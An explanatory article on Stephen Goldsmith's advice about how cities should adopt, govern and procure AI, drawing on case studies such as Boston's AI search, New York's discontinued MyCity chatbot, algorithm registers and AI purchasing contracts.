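# Stephen Goldsmith on how cities should govern and buy AI

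## Who Goldsmith is and how he weighs AI's benefits against its risks

Stephen Goldsmith (born 1946) is an American politician and academic who writes about how city governments use data and artificial intelligence (AI). A Republican, he was the prosecutor of Marion County, Indiana, from 1979 to 1990, mayor of Indianapolis from 1992 to 2000, and a deputy mayor of New York City under Michael Bloomberg in 2010 and 2011. According to his official biography, Data-Smart City Solutions' *Stephen Goldsmith*, he became known in Indianapolis for public-private partnerships, competition and privatization. He is now a professor of urban policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and directs Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard program that publishes research and case studies for local officials.

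He also hosts the program's podcast, where he gives much of his advice on AI, often in answer to questions from its producer, Betsy Gardner. This advice is looser than a policy paper, and some of it takes the form of stories.

A few terms come up throughout. An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn information into a result. New York City has one that uses geographic and demographic data to help officials decide which child welfare cases to review, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. Some New York offices use ChatGPT to draft emails. Procurement is the process by which a government chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. It often starts with a request for proposals (RFP), a public document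 that describes what the government wants and invites vendors to bid. Discretion is a public employee's authority to choose among permitted actions in a particular case. For example, a health inspector may be able to either warn a restaurant or fine it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify that choice to someone who can question and judge it.

### Problems first, tools second

In Data-Smart City Solutions' 2026 podcast episode *The 100th Episode Mailbag!*, Gardner asked Goldsmith what a city should consider before taking on new technology. "That's backwards," he replied. He said a city should first ask what problems it has, then which technologies would help solve them. He gave much the same answer when she asked how to tell useful AI from hype.

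Looking back on 2024 in Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Year in Review* (2025), Goldsmith suggested starting with the services that matter most to residents and the grades residents give them, and only then turning to the data. He complained of a fixation on "bright shiny objects" and admitted that he shares it. A year later, in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Rethinking Government in 2026* (2025), he applied the same approach to staff training. He would find a problem and the employee who has it, organize and clean the relevant data, and then train that employee, rather than begin with a course on generative AI. His example is an assistant transportation commissioner whose potholes keep coming back in the same places.

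Not everyone around Goldsmith agrees that training should come before tools. Mitch Weiss, a Harvard Business School professor and a guest on Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, guessed that governments have put too much weight on training and too little on simply giving people the tools. On the same episode, Boston's chief information officer, Santi Garces, gave some evidence for Goldsmith's view. Boston has given employees access to AI tools for more than two years, but most of those with access don't use them often.

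A problem-first rule is easy to satisfy, because a vendor or a keen official can find some problem to attach to nearly any product. In *Next Level Responsiveness*, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) propose a stricter test. They argue that mayors should adopt technologies that make government more responsive to residents, and judge them by whether residents' lives improve in ways they can feel. Applying that test requires someone to measure the results.

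### The child-support story

Goldsmith supports pressing ahead despite objections with an example from his years as a prosecutor. Prosecutors in the Midwest help parents, mostly mothers, collect child support. His office brought in new technology and, as he told it in Data-Smart City Solutions' mailbag episode, raised collections from $900,000 a year to $38 million without hiring anyone. Mothers then began calling to ask about their court dates or whether the check was in the mail, and the office had nobody to answer. Someone offered him an automated phone system that would let callers key in their Social Security and case numbers to get an answer. People objected that it wouldn't work, and that poor parents wouldn't know how to use it if it did. The system received 6,000 calls on the first day.

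Goldsmith concluded that bureaucracies can be patronizing and would rather make people put up with a bad service than trust them with a new one. The 6,000 calls are decent evidence against the objection that poor parents couldn't use the system, but it would be a stretch to conclude much more from them.

Goldsmith is recalling the figures nearly half a century later, and he places the episode in "like 1978 or something", before he took office. By his own account, collections rose first and caused the calls, so the phone system didn't cause the increase. Today's chatbots also work differently, because generative AI composes new answers, while a system that looks up a court date under a case number retrieves a stored one, which may be outdated.

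### Redesign before automation, and a person in the decision

Goldsmith believes Indianapolis was the first American city to put transactions online, but he now considers part of how the city did it a mistake. In Data-Smart City Solutions' review of 2025, he said the city for a time ran an "e-government" parallel to its regular government, when it should have been changing how the government itself worked. He therefore warns that AI tools can't be "cute things" on top of old procedures.

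Goldsmith's usual example is permits. He thinks a homeowner who wants to remodel a kitchen should get a permit in two hours instead of two months, without fighting through five or ten agencies. A chatbot that explains the agencies does not reduce how many the homeowner must deal with. His *Transforming City Operations with StatGPT* (2025) applies the idea to performance management. It proposes adding generative AI to the "stat" meetings where city leaders question managers about their numbers, so that supervisors can query the data themselves in ordinary language.

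He doesn't apply the redesign rule strictly. He recalls that when he was deputy mayor, about 60% of the 20 to 25 million calls a year to one city call center were requests for information, such as whether a car had to move that day. He would happily have machines answer those calls and free the staff for harder cases, even though that automates a process mostly unchanged.

According to the written introduction to Data-Smart City Solutions' mailbag episode, the episode explains "why AI alone should never drive government decisions", but Goldsmith doesn't use that wording in the conversation. He describes a health inspector who arrives at a restaurant with its whole record on a tablet and chooses whether to coach the owner, issue a warning or write a ticket. The inspector documents the choice, and supervisors use AI to compare how different inspectors treat different neighborhoods and ethnic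 groups. Goldsmith says the review creates accountability and the inspector's discretion creates responsiveness. This arrangement fits decisions that officials make but gives less guidance about software that answers residents without an employee in between.

### Comparing AI with the service as it now runs

Goldsmith says cities will make mistakes with AI, some of them "front page mistakes" and some "page 50 mistakes". He calls privacy, security and algorithmic bias (errors that fall more heavily on some groups than others) really serious, but leaves them to people who know more about them and spends his own time on the benefits. His 2018 warning about burdensome disclosure rules shows the same leaning. He is candid about this focus, but it leaves his account of the benefits much more developed than his account of the risks.

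What he does offer is a way to think about error. In New York he worked on reducing ambulance calls so that crews could reach the most urgent patients faster. A change like that will help many people and hurt someone, because "perfection is impossible". So a city should measure the existing service, publicly, before it changes anything. When something later goes wrong, the mayor can apologize and also show that, say, 400 people are alive who would otherwise have died. (The 400 is his illustration, not a reported result.)

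This is a good argument, because people get used to the failures of an existing service and stop counting them, while every failure of its replacement gets attention. Without a baseline, a city ends up comparing the new system with an imaginary perfect one. But a new system usually helps some people and hurts others, and better results overall don't settle whether the city has treated the people it hurts fairly. The question of bias, which Goldsmith leaves to others, therefore still matters.

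Boston has made roughly the kind of comparison Goldsmith wants, between its AI search and its traditional search. The AI search takes a resident's question and writes a summary from several city web pages. It used Google's Gemini model and ran on the site's 60 most visited pages. According to the City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 34.3% of feedback on the AI search was positive as of December 2025, compared with 10.9% for the traditional search.

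In Data-Smart City Solutions' episode on agentic AI, Garces described how the city switched to AI search. The city already knew that only about one in ten users had a good experience with its existing search. It tried AI search on one page, then on about 50, and collected tens of thousands of pieces of feedback. It also found that the old and new systems cost about the same, and then switched. Garces called the result 3.4 times better, though the published percentages give a ratio closer to 3.1.

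This is decent evidence that people who leave feedback prefer the new search. It also shows why a baseline is useful, because 34% sounds poor by itself, and Garces himself said it was "still not great". But the figures don't measure whether the answers are right. Someone who gets a clear, confident, wrong answer about a parking rule may well rate it highly, because they won't discover the mistake until they get a ticket. A list of links may get a bad rating for being tedious, even when the correct page is at the top. To compare accuracy, Boston would need to put the same questions to both systems and check what a user would learn from each against the city's rules.

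Even satisfaction didn't improve for everyone. After the switch, city employees complained that the search terms they relied on had stopped working. The old search had suited people who already knew what they were looking for.

### New York's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity online portal in the fall of 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages about business. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it gave illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists several wrong answers, including that businesses could take a cut of workers' tips or refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare cases.

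Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. When the reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

It was still unreliable more than a year later, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Auditors asked the same question about business trash and got a refusal, then a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city's technology office, which disputed the audit, reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures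 are based on about the same 50 negative ratings, but the office's figure in effect counts everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied with it.

The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The office claimed more than 95%, but the auditors recalculated the August 2025 figure using all the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also doubted the underlying reports.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). New York is still pursuing other uses of AI. City & State found that the transportation department was expanding a pilot of AI sensors that analyze street traffic.

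Whether Goldsmith's test would have caught this depends on what the city chose to measure. The chatbot was meant to solve a real problem, helping business owners find out what the rules are. It was also more convenient than the status quo. In March 2024 the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, praised it for serving people around the clock without putting them on hold, and Goldsmith makes a very similar case for his phone system. User ratings might not have revealed the problem either. Twenty of 70 ratings were positive, or 28.6%, which is not far below the share for Boston's AI search and well above the share for Boston's old one. The samples and the tools differ too much for a proper comparison, but a city that looked only at feedback could easily have called the chatbot a success.

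An official could have found the tips error before launch by testing for correctness with a list of common legal questions and the right answers, much as reporters found it afterwards. Goldsmith tells cities to benchmark the status quo, but in these conversations he doesn't say that accuracy must be one of the benchmarks, or that one piece of illegal advice should outweigh many minutes saved on hold. New York was also poorly placed to run any version of his test. The New York City Comptroller's auditors asked the technology office for documents showing the "current state" of services when the MyCity project began, and the office produced none.

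Goldsmith's redesign rule would have served New York better. The auditors found that, outside childcare, MyCity mostly sent people to existing city websites under new branding, which is the kind of layer on top of old government that he warns about. His advice to "fail fast" would also have served the city better. In the mailbag episode, Gardner reminded him that Dallas gives an AI tool 12 months to show a return and shuts it off if it doesn't, and Goldsmith called that "a really good point". New York kept its chatbot running for about 22 months after the first reports that it was telling businesses to break the law.

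## Explaining algorithms to the public and setting rules for staff

Goldsmith was writing about how much cities should tell residents about the algorithms they use before generative AI reached city offices. In March 2018, he and Chris Bousquet, a researcher at Data-Smart City Solutions, published *The Right Way to Regulate Algorithms* in CityLab, a news site about cities. In the summer of 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca had proposed a bill on algorithmic transparency. Academics and advocates wanted radical openness, local technology companies wanted the city to consider private interests, and officials worried about security. The council settled on a task force of experts that would recommend rules to the mayor, and Goldsmith and Bousquet wrote their column to advise it.

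### Four things to disclose

They asked cities to disclose four things. A city should say why it uses an algorithm, so residents can judge the aim and later compare the results with it. It should say which data went into the model and why, so people can spot data tainted by past discrimination. It should describe how the developers analyzed the data. And it should publish how well the algorithm performs, including any vendor evaluations and the city's own figures on whether the goal has been met.

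Describing the analysis is different from publishing the source code, the program's actual instructions. Goldsmith and Bousquet thought publishing code was potentially dangerous and of no help to most residents. Code can expose security weaknesses, and it often belongs to a private company. As a better model they pointed to the New York Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, which had explained how it used a Monte Carlo technique to optimize funding for a school lunch program. (A Monte Carlo technique runs a calculation many times with random inputs to see the range of likely results.)

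They are right about most residents, since few people can read code, and the code of a machine-learning system reveals little without the data it learned from. But residents also depend on researchers and journalists who can read code. Someone has to see a program to check whether a written description of it is accurate. A city could let an outside auditor inspect the code in confidence, a middle course that the column doesn't discuss.

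### What the four would reveal about predictive policing

The column's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. In 2015 the New York Police Department ran a 45-day test of Azavea's HunchLab, which uses factors such as past crime and closeness to bars and bus stops. The department also tried other companies' products, adopted none, and designed its own system using what it had learned. The Brennan Center for Justice at New York University had to sue to get some of the department's correspondence with the companies, and even then the public knew little about the system in use.

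The purpose is hard to state here because predicting crime is a different goal from reducing it, and an accurate forecast may not prevent any crime. Goldsmith and Bousquet mention a RAND Corporation study of a similar program in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no measurable effect on crime.

The description of the data should be more specific than "historic crime". Arrests depend partly on where officers already patrol. If officers have arrested more black teenagers for drug possession in poor neighborhoods, a model trained on those arrests will send more officers to the same neighborhoods. A model trained on burglaries that victims reported has less of this problem. The description of the analysis should explain how police turn a forecast into a patrol, including how large an area the forecast covers and whether a commander can overrule it.

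How well the forecasts perform is the most valuable thing to disclose and the hardest to get right, because the police can affect the results. Officers who go to a block because of a forecast will find more offenses there, which will make the forecast look correct. A department would need to publish stops and arrests by neighborhood, along with measures that depend less on where it sends its officers, such as victims' reports.

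Goldsmith and Bousquet also warned that heavy reporting duties could push cities back to deciding by intuition. This is a fair concern, since a commander's hunch may be just as biased as a model and doesn't have to be reported. But they weaken the warning by saying that developers already discuss these matters in private, so reporting mostly requires better documentation. If so, the first three disclosures should be easy. The fourth may be harder, because an agency that has never measured its results would have to do that first.

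### New York's task force and its inventory

The task force's members struggled to get basic information about the systems the city was using. In April 2019 The Verge reported, in *New York City's algorithm task force is fracturing*, that some of them were accusing the city of not being transparent. When the final report came out that November, a member called the whole exercise a waste, according to The Verge's *NYC's algorithm task force was 'a waste,' member says* (2019). The task force needed a list of the city's algorithms before it could use Goldsmith and Bousquet's sensible list of things to disclose about each one.

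New York has since started one. Local Law 35 of 2021 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The latest edition, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025 and lists 86 tools from 19 agencies, while another 39 agencies reported none. The total was 31 in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 55 in 2024. There is no sign in these totals that the reporting requirement has discouraged the city from using algorithms, although some of the growth may reflect better reporting instead of more use.

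The total also mixes very different things. It includes automatic captions on Zoom, Google Translate, and the one-time use of Anthropic's Claude to help draft a list of city agencies. It excludes an online form that applies fixed eligibility rules for a benefit, because under the city's definition the form involves no data analysis, even though a family could lose a benefit if the form were badly programmed.

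Of the four disclosures, the inventory covers purpose and data reasonably well and analysis unevenly, but it has no required field for performance. The Administration for Children's Services uses a child welfare model to choose about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality review. According to the inventory entry, reviewers and investigators never see the scores, and the agency tested the model on 205,241 past observations, but the entry omits the test result. The entry for the MyCity chatbot likewise includes the shutdown but omits the illegal advice.

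The police department reported three tools: facial recognition, a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter, and Patternizr, which looks for crimes similar enough to be part of one pattern. The department built Patternizr itself, and its entry describes the training data, about 10,000 past patterns for each of three crime types, and lists the five kinds of similarity the models compare. The entries for the two vendor tools list the training data as proprietary, a gap that cities can try to close in their contracts.

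None of the three predicts where crime will occur, which was the purpose of the system described in the 2018 column. A resident can't tell from the inventory whether the department stopped using that system, decided it fell outside the definition, or left it out.

### Can agencies be trusted to report themselves?

Reporting is compulsory in New York, but each agency decides what it has to report. The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli (a different official from the city comptroller who audited MyCity), criticized this arrangement in a follow-up to his 2023 audit, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). He credited the city with defining AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening a steering committee and beginning to assess risks. But the city still had no complete inventory and no consistent citywide standards, and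 some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The technology office responded by pointing to the record number of tools in its report, but a longer list can still be incomplete.

New York State has a similar problem. Its inventory leaves out purely internal tools and carries a disclaimer that nobody has independently validated the entries. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) noted that the inventory includes two tools from the Department of Motor Vehicles but omits the facial recognition the department has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Agencies can also ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, and it is unclear how many have.

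*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), which Goldsmith wrote with Yang, cites a critique of algorithm registers, which are public lists of the automated systems a government uses. The critique dealt with early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki. Amsterdam's then had three entries, including one for automated parking control, and Helsinki's had five, mostly chatbots. A register like that can reassure residents while leaving out the systems that could hurt them most. Even a complete register doesn't give people a way to challenge a decision, and DiNapoli found that New York City had no formal process for handling public concerns about AI.

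Still, publishing the list has done some good, because it let the public suggest improvements. In the summer of 2025 the city's technology office held four public sessions in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about how much autonomy each tool has and how often staff use it.

Self-reporting probably works well enough for tools that agencies don't mind disclosing, but it is weakest for the ones they would rather not discuss, which a register most needs to include. Someone outside the agency therefore has to compare its entries with contracts, budgets and news reports. New York's council passed laws in 2025 creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze the city's tools, assess their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State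 in July that the budget included six positions for it, but by late August had announced nothing more. Six people could plausibly review 86 tools, but finding tools that agencies didn't report will be harder.

### Boston's rules for staff

Registers suit systems that an agency buys or builds. But generative AI often came into city offices when employees opened ChatGPT in a browser. The city might have no contract to examine or project to register, so it had to tell its staff directly what they could do.

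Boston was one of the first American cities to try. Garces, its chief information officer, issued *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) on May 18, 2023, for all city agencies except the public schools. He gave employees three main rules:

- Check everything the AI produces, especially before using it in public communication or a decision.
- Disclose the use of AI, including which model and version. A sample credit line reads "This text was summarized using Google Bard".
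- Keep sensitive or private information out of prompts, because the companies that run the tools might use it.

Along with these rules, he urged staff to try the tools themselves. He suggested using them to draft memos and job descriptions, simplify language, write code and compose a jingle about renewable electricity. In Route Fifty's *Boston looks to boost employee productivity with generative AI guidance* (2023), he described the aim as getting workers to "experiment responsibly". Employees remained responsible for the result, just as they are when autocorrect changes the meaning of a sentence.

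The detailed advice in the guidelines is better than the general principles. Staff who plan to base a decision on an AI summary should read the whole original document. They should have a proficient person check any translation into a language they can't read before using it, and they should understand any code before putting it to real use. Reading the whole document uses up much of the time the summary saved, so busy staff could easily skip that step, and the guidelines include no way to find out who did.

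Garces accepted that risk on purpose. He told InnovateUS, which trains public servants, that a policy on AI use should be based on trust in people and be as simple as possible. He meant these guidelines to be temporary.

The City of Boston replaced them with a much firmer formal policy on January 28, 2025, and updated it on March 6, 2026. Employees must complete the city's training on generative AI before they get access to its tools. They can use any kind of data with tools the city developed, but only data of medium or low sensitivity with outside products it has approved. They can't use any other generative AI tool for city work. In 2023 Garces had invited staff to try ChatGPT and Bard, but under the current policy they can't use either unless it appears in the city's AI inventory.

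The policy also bans employees from using generative AI to decide who is eligible for services or benefits, to evaluate candidates for jobs or promotions, or to produce deceptive content. They can't use it to impersonate someone without that person's explicit consent, or to translate vital documents without permission from the city's language access team. The city has also tightened its rules on meeting notes. The 2023 guidelines suggested outside products such as Fathom for transcribing audio. Staff now can't use outside products for meeting notes, and they need informed consent from everyone involved to use the city's own tools.

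The disclosure rule, one of the original three, has weakened. The main text of the policy has no general duty to disclose the use of AI, but the ban on deceptive content covers the worst cases. Residents can therefore be less sure than in 2023 that the city will tell them when software wrote a letter they receive, although a credit line on every email that AI had touched might soon mean very little.

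The ban on using AI to decide eligibility is also ambiguous. If a caseworker rejects an application after reading only an AI tool's summary of it, the caseworker has formally made the decision. It is less clear whether the tool determined the outcome, and the policy's list of bans doesn't settle the question.

### How strict other cities are

Cities agree on many of these rules. San Francisco Digital Services' *AI Guidelines* tells staff to always check facts and disclose the use of generative AI, and never to enter sensitive information into public tools. Boston set the same three rules in 2023 in milder language. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also requires a person to review AI-generated content before official use, and extends its guidelines to contractors, vendors and volunteers.

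The bigger difference from Boston is that San José made it easier to find out when an employee had broken a rule. The city wrote its 2023 guidelines as rules that staff must follow, and warned them that the public could request their prompts under the state's public records law. StateScoop reported that employees also had to cite and record every use of generative AI, including by filling out a special form. While a credit line like Boston's informs the reader of one document, the form gives San José a record it can search later, for example to see which departments rely on AI most or to trace an error that appears in several places.

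Goldsmith and Bousquet's warning about burden applies better to this form than to the disclosures they were writing about. A city buys a policing system once and may use it for years, so spending a few days explaining it is a small burden. An employee might use a chatbot ten times in a morning. If each use requires a form, some employees will stop using the chatbot and others will use it without filling out the form. Boston instead controls which tools employees can use and for what purposes, which takes less paperwork but leaves a less complete record of use.

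Boston's technology department can add or remove banned uses of AI at its discretion, as long as it gives employees clear notice. This flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also means that residents who value the ban on AI eligibility decisions are relying on the department's continued good judgment.

### What Goldsmith says about such rules

Goldsmith has interviewed Garces repeatedly on his podcast, but their conversations don't support crediting Goldsmith with Boston's approach. In their first conversation on generative AI, *Redefining City Governance with Generative AI*, neither man discusses the guidelines. Garces, not Goldsmith, says that cities should spend time on risk and ethics, before turning to what the technology makes possible. In *Generative AI and the Possibility Government*, Goldsmith again sets privacy and security aside, though he calls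 them legitimate issues. He opens *StatGPT*, from August 2025, by saying that many people are talking about how to regulate generative AI, and then asks Garces for the three "coolest" applications in Boston.

Goldsmith came closer to the subject in September 2023, when Luis Videgaray, a former Mexican finance minister who works on AI policy at MIT, was a guest on the Data-Smart City Pod. Videgaray described three levels of AI use in a city. At the simplest, employees use free tools such as ChatGPT, and the city's main job is to set rules. At the second, the city connects AI to its own data, and at the third and most ambitious, the city changes how it works. Goldsmith said he was trying to write a paper about some combination of the second and third levels. In his later work, he likewise offers mayors much more guidance on redesigning operations such as a permit office than on drafting rules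 for staff.

Goldsmith asked Videgaray how an official could watch for bias and privacy violations, and suggested that somebody should sell AI tools to hold other AI accountable. Videgaray replied that useful tools exist but that buying them would not solve the problem, because AI systems can behave unpredictably and need continuing attention. A person would also have to decide what counts as unfair and what to do about any bias the software finds.

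Boston's training course is compulsory, while Goldsmith prefers to begin with a problem, though he also said in Data-Smart City Solutions' review of 2025 that government needs to spend more on training. Both approaches can be right, because a short course on what never to put in a prompt serves a different purpose from lessons in analyzing potholes. A city could require the short course for everyone and offer the lessons only to people who would use them.

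Garces makes most of the case for encouraging experiments. In the possibility government episode, he said Boston involved its staff early because the technology was going to arrive anyway, and because parks workers know best what AI could do for parks. He added that a failure of imagination in delivering services can be as harmful as bad uses of the technology. In Data-Smart City Solutions' episode on agentic AI, he said government makes what statisticians call a type two error, meaning it is too afraid to try things it should be doing. Goldsmith called this a "great answer."

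## Buying AI from vendors

Most cities buy their AI instead of building it. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that five of the cities couldn't develop AI tools themselves. Such a city often knows only what the vendor has told it about a tool, so it can't tell residents any more than that.

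In a 2023 column for the magazine Government Technology, Goldsmith and Juncheng Yang, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, called procurement "one of the most critical steps" in making sure that governments use AI appropriately. One reason is that several companies may supply parts of a single product. A chatbot might come from one company, run on a second company's model and keep its records on a third company's servers, so a city that discovers a leak may not know which company is responsible. Citing Videgaray, Goldsmith and Yang added that dealing with vendors will get more complicated as more of them put generative AI in their products.

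Sellers also know more than buyers. Goldsmith learned this as mayor, when Indianapolis put its entire information technology operation out to bid. Goldsmith and Gardner (2023), in *Procuring Digital Infrastructure*, recall that his team had trouble defining where the agreed work ended and extra work began. The team turned to one of the few law firms in the country with experience of such deals.

### Audits, advisers and a way out

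Goldsmith and Yang want public agencies to learn to audit AI systems periodically, an idea they credit to the law professor Cary Coglianese and the law clerk Erik Lampmann. They don't specify what an auditor should check or how often. Repeated audits make sense because a vendor can change its model after the sale, which would make the city's pre-purchase test out of date.

They also think cities will need outside advisers of their own as they outsource more technical work. A good adviser can spot a bad contract clause or a meaningless accuracy figure. But the city still needs an employee who can tell whether the adviser is any good.

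The column has only a brief warning against relying too much on one vendor, but Goldsmith has since developed the point. In Data-Smart City Solutions' mailbag episode, he said cities should require each product to work with the rest of their systems, partly so they can "get rid of one of those companies" without disrupting everything else. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *From Asphalt to Algorithms*, he argues that shared standards and control over its own data let a city switch vendors without rebuilding its foundations. Goldsmith and Gardner want the original contract to settle what happens to data and users when a vendor leaves, because residents worry about their personal data when an app suddenly disappears.

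A city needs both legal and technical protection, because a right to cancel a contract is worth little if the city can't export its records in a form another company can use.

### How progressive delivery works

Goldsmith and Yang's main proposal is the progressive delivery model, in which government and vendor design the product together before fixing its price and schedule. Jill Jamieson, an infrastructure adviser, explains the steps in Goldsmith and Gardner's paper:

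1. The city holds a competition and chooses a contractor.
2. The two sign a preliminary agreement. They work out the scope, design and risks together, and the contractor shows the city how it arrives at its cost estimates.
3. When the design is about 60% complete, the contractor makes a binding offer with a full scope, a schedule and either a fixed or a maximum price.
4. The city decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the two sign a second agreement and the contractor delivers the project.

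The city can leave at any time during the preliminary phase. It can drop the project, or it can keep the designs and hold a new competition to build it.

Jamieson thinks the model suits projects that are hard to define in advance, but not those whose scope and risks are already clear. She also warns that unless the city watches its contractor closely during the preliminary phase, the city may serve the contractor's interests or pay a questionable price, with no competing bids to compare it with.

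The model comes from construction, and a 60% complete design means more for a bridge than for an AI product that already exists. With AI, the main uncertainty is often how well the product will work with the city's own records and residents. The preliminary phase should therefore end with a test on real cases. Goldsmith and Yang call for "adaptive testing" but give no example of a city that has bought AI this way. The closest example in Goldsmith and Gardner's paper is Pitch Long Beach!, a program in which companies propose pilots to the California city and the winners test their technology there.

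### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a city wants software that sorts permit applications (all the figures here are invented). It could sign a fixed contract for $900,000 that it can't cancel. Or it could buy in phases, paying $60,000 for design and testing and, if it goes ahead, another $960,000, which is more than the fixed price because the rival bidders are gone by then.

If the city goes ahead, the phased contract costs $1,020,000, which is $120,000 more than the fixed one. If the test goes badly and the city stops, it loses $60,000 instead of $900,000. With a probability *p* of going ahead, the expected cost of buying in phases is $60,000 + *p* × $960,000, which is less than the fixed contract's $900,000 when *p* is below 87.5%. At even odds, the phased contract costs $540,000 on average. A city that is 95% sure of going ahead would expect to pay $972,000 for the phased contract,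 and should probably take the fixed one.

This sum includes only payments to the vendor. It excludes the staff time needed for joint design and the burden on residents of waiting longer for a good system. It also excludes the harm a bad system does when a city feels obliged to use it because it has already paid, which is a reason to favor phases.

The calculation also assumes that the city will stop if the test goes badly. Officials who have spent months designing a product with a vendor may not want to stop. If they would go ahead regardless of the result, the city has paid an extra $120,000 for an option to stop that it will never use.

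The comparison also favors phases by assuming that the city can't leave the fixed contract. Goldsmith and Gardner recommend the standard clauses that let a government end a contract for convenience. If leaving the fixed contract early cost the city $300,000 in total, phases would be cheaper only when the chance of going ahead was below about 67%.

### The 2025 column, and whose ideas are in it

Goldsmith wrote about procurement again in early 2025, with Gardner, in a Government Technology column titled *Collaboration Can Enable an Age of AI Innovation*. They had just attended the first summit of the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that shares AI policies and contracts. Much of the column reports what members of an expert panel said there, so not all of its ideas are Goldsmith's.

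Kimberly Barnard, who buys technology for the Golden Gate Bridge district, recommended cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy together or share contracts and terms. She said it was faster and gave buyers more support. Kailey Burger Ayogu of Harvard's Government Performance Lab endorsed questioning several vendors before issuing an RFP. She also suggested using generative AI to help draft RFPs and find language in earlier contracts. Mariel Reed, who works for the startup Pavilion, pointed to the coalition's new contract repository, where officials can read other governments' contracts and contact vendors.

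In their 2023 paper, Goldsmith and Gardner had already recommended confidential meetings with potential bidders before an RFP and the use of other governments' contracts. Early meetings help with the knowledge gap because rival companies are usually happy to explain the weaknesses of each other's products. But a vendor can also use the meetings to steer a city toward requirements that only its own product meets, and confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to detect.

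The advice on contract language is the authors' own. They want it flexible enough to allow for change but certain enough for a fair competition, and broad enough for unusual solutions without taking on too much risk. It should also require enough data for useful predictions without endangering privacy. They describe the problem well but don't offer a sample clause. One approach would be to specify the result and leave the method open. For example, a contract could let the vendor replace its model at any time, as long as the new version passes the same test as the old one, a condition every bidder could price.

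Goldsmith and Gardner also propose using AI to check contractors' work. It could review photos or video of a contracted service much faster than a person could, and find promised service levels that nobody is monitoring. Speakers at a panel they moderated said governments already use AI to gauge residents' satisfaction with city services from their comments. Goldsmith and Gardner suggest checking those comments for remarks about contractors too.

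### What the GovAI Coalition offers

San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with about 50 agencies. Kim and Kesari (2026) write in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that it has grown to more than 3,000 members across 900 agencies. Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that the San José City Council voted unanimously in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, which the city's chief information officer said would give it access to philanthropic money.

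Two of its templates are especially useful to buyers. In *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, Polsky and Doty (2024) explain that vendors fill in an AI FactSheet about a product's training data, test results and bias. Standard contract clauses require the vendor to keep the sheet accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias effectively. Doty works for San José, so she isn't a neutral judge of the templates. But she and Polsky give a good example of why buyers need them. When an agency was trying to compare translation software, one vendor said its product's accuracy figure was proprietary.

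Goldsmith is enthusiastic about the coalition. In Government Technology's *Innovation Leadership Is Not Easy, but Tools, Help Are There*, he stressed the buying power that state and local governments have together. He reported the coalition board's figures that 77% of member agencies had used its policy template and nearly half were using its vendor agreement. (The magazine helped produce the summit he was writing about.)

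Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the parts of the agreement that mattered most to them. This is sensible for a city with particular needs, but it weakens the coalition's bargaining position, because a vendor that dislikes a clause can hope the next city will leave it out.

### AI that arrives without an RFP

In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using predictive policing software from Palantir. The company had donated it, so the deal didn't trigger the usual checks on purchases, including debate and approval by the city council. Key officials and council members didn't know about it, according to Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*.

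In their interviews, Johnson and colleagues found many other ways around the RFP. Employees use free tools, or buy cheap ones with a government purchasing card. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Vendors add AI features to software a city already has. Cities also "piggyback" on a contract another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. An IT leader in one city said his department had trouble finding out about small purchases before colleagues made them.

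The researchers conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal solicitations. This is plausible, but they didn't count purchases. They interviewed 19 people, mostly from large cities and found through personal contacts. Counting tools would also give a $5 pilot as much weight as a policing system. Still, even a free tool can be dangerous, as the New Orleans case shows.

Goldsmith's advice has a serious gap. Progressive delivery, early meetings with vendors and careful RFPs have no effect on a tool that a city receives as a gift or through a software update. Piggybacking on another agency's contract is even a form of the cooperative purchasing he recommends.

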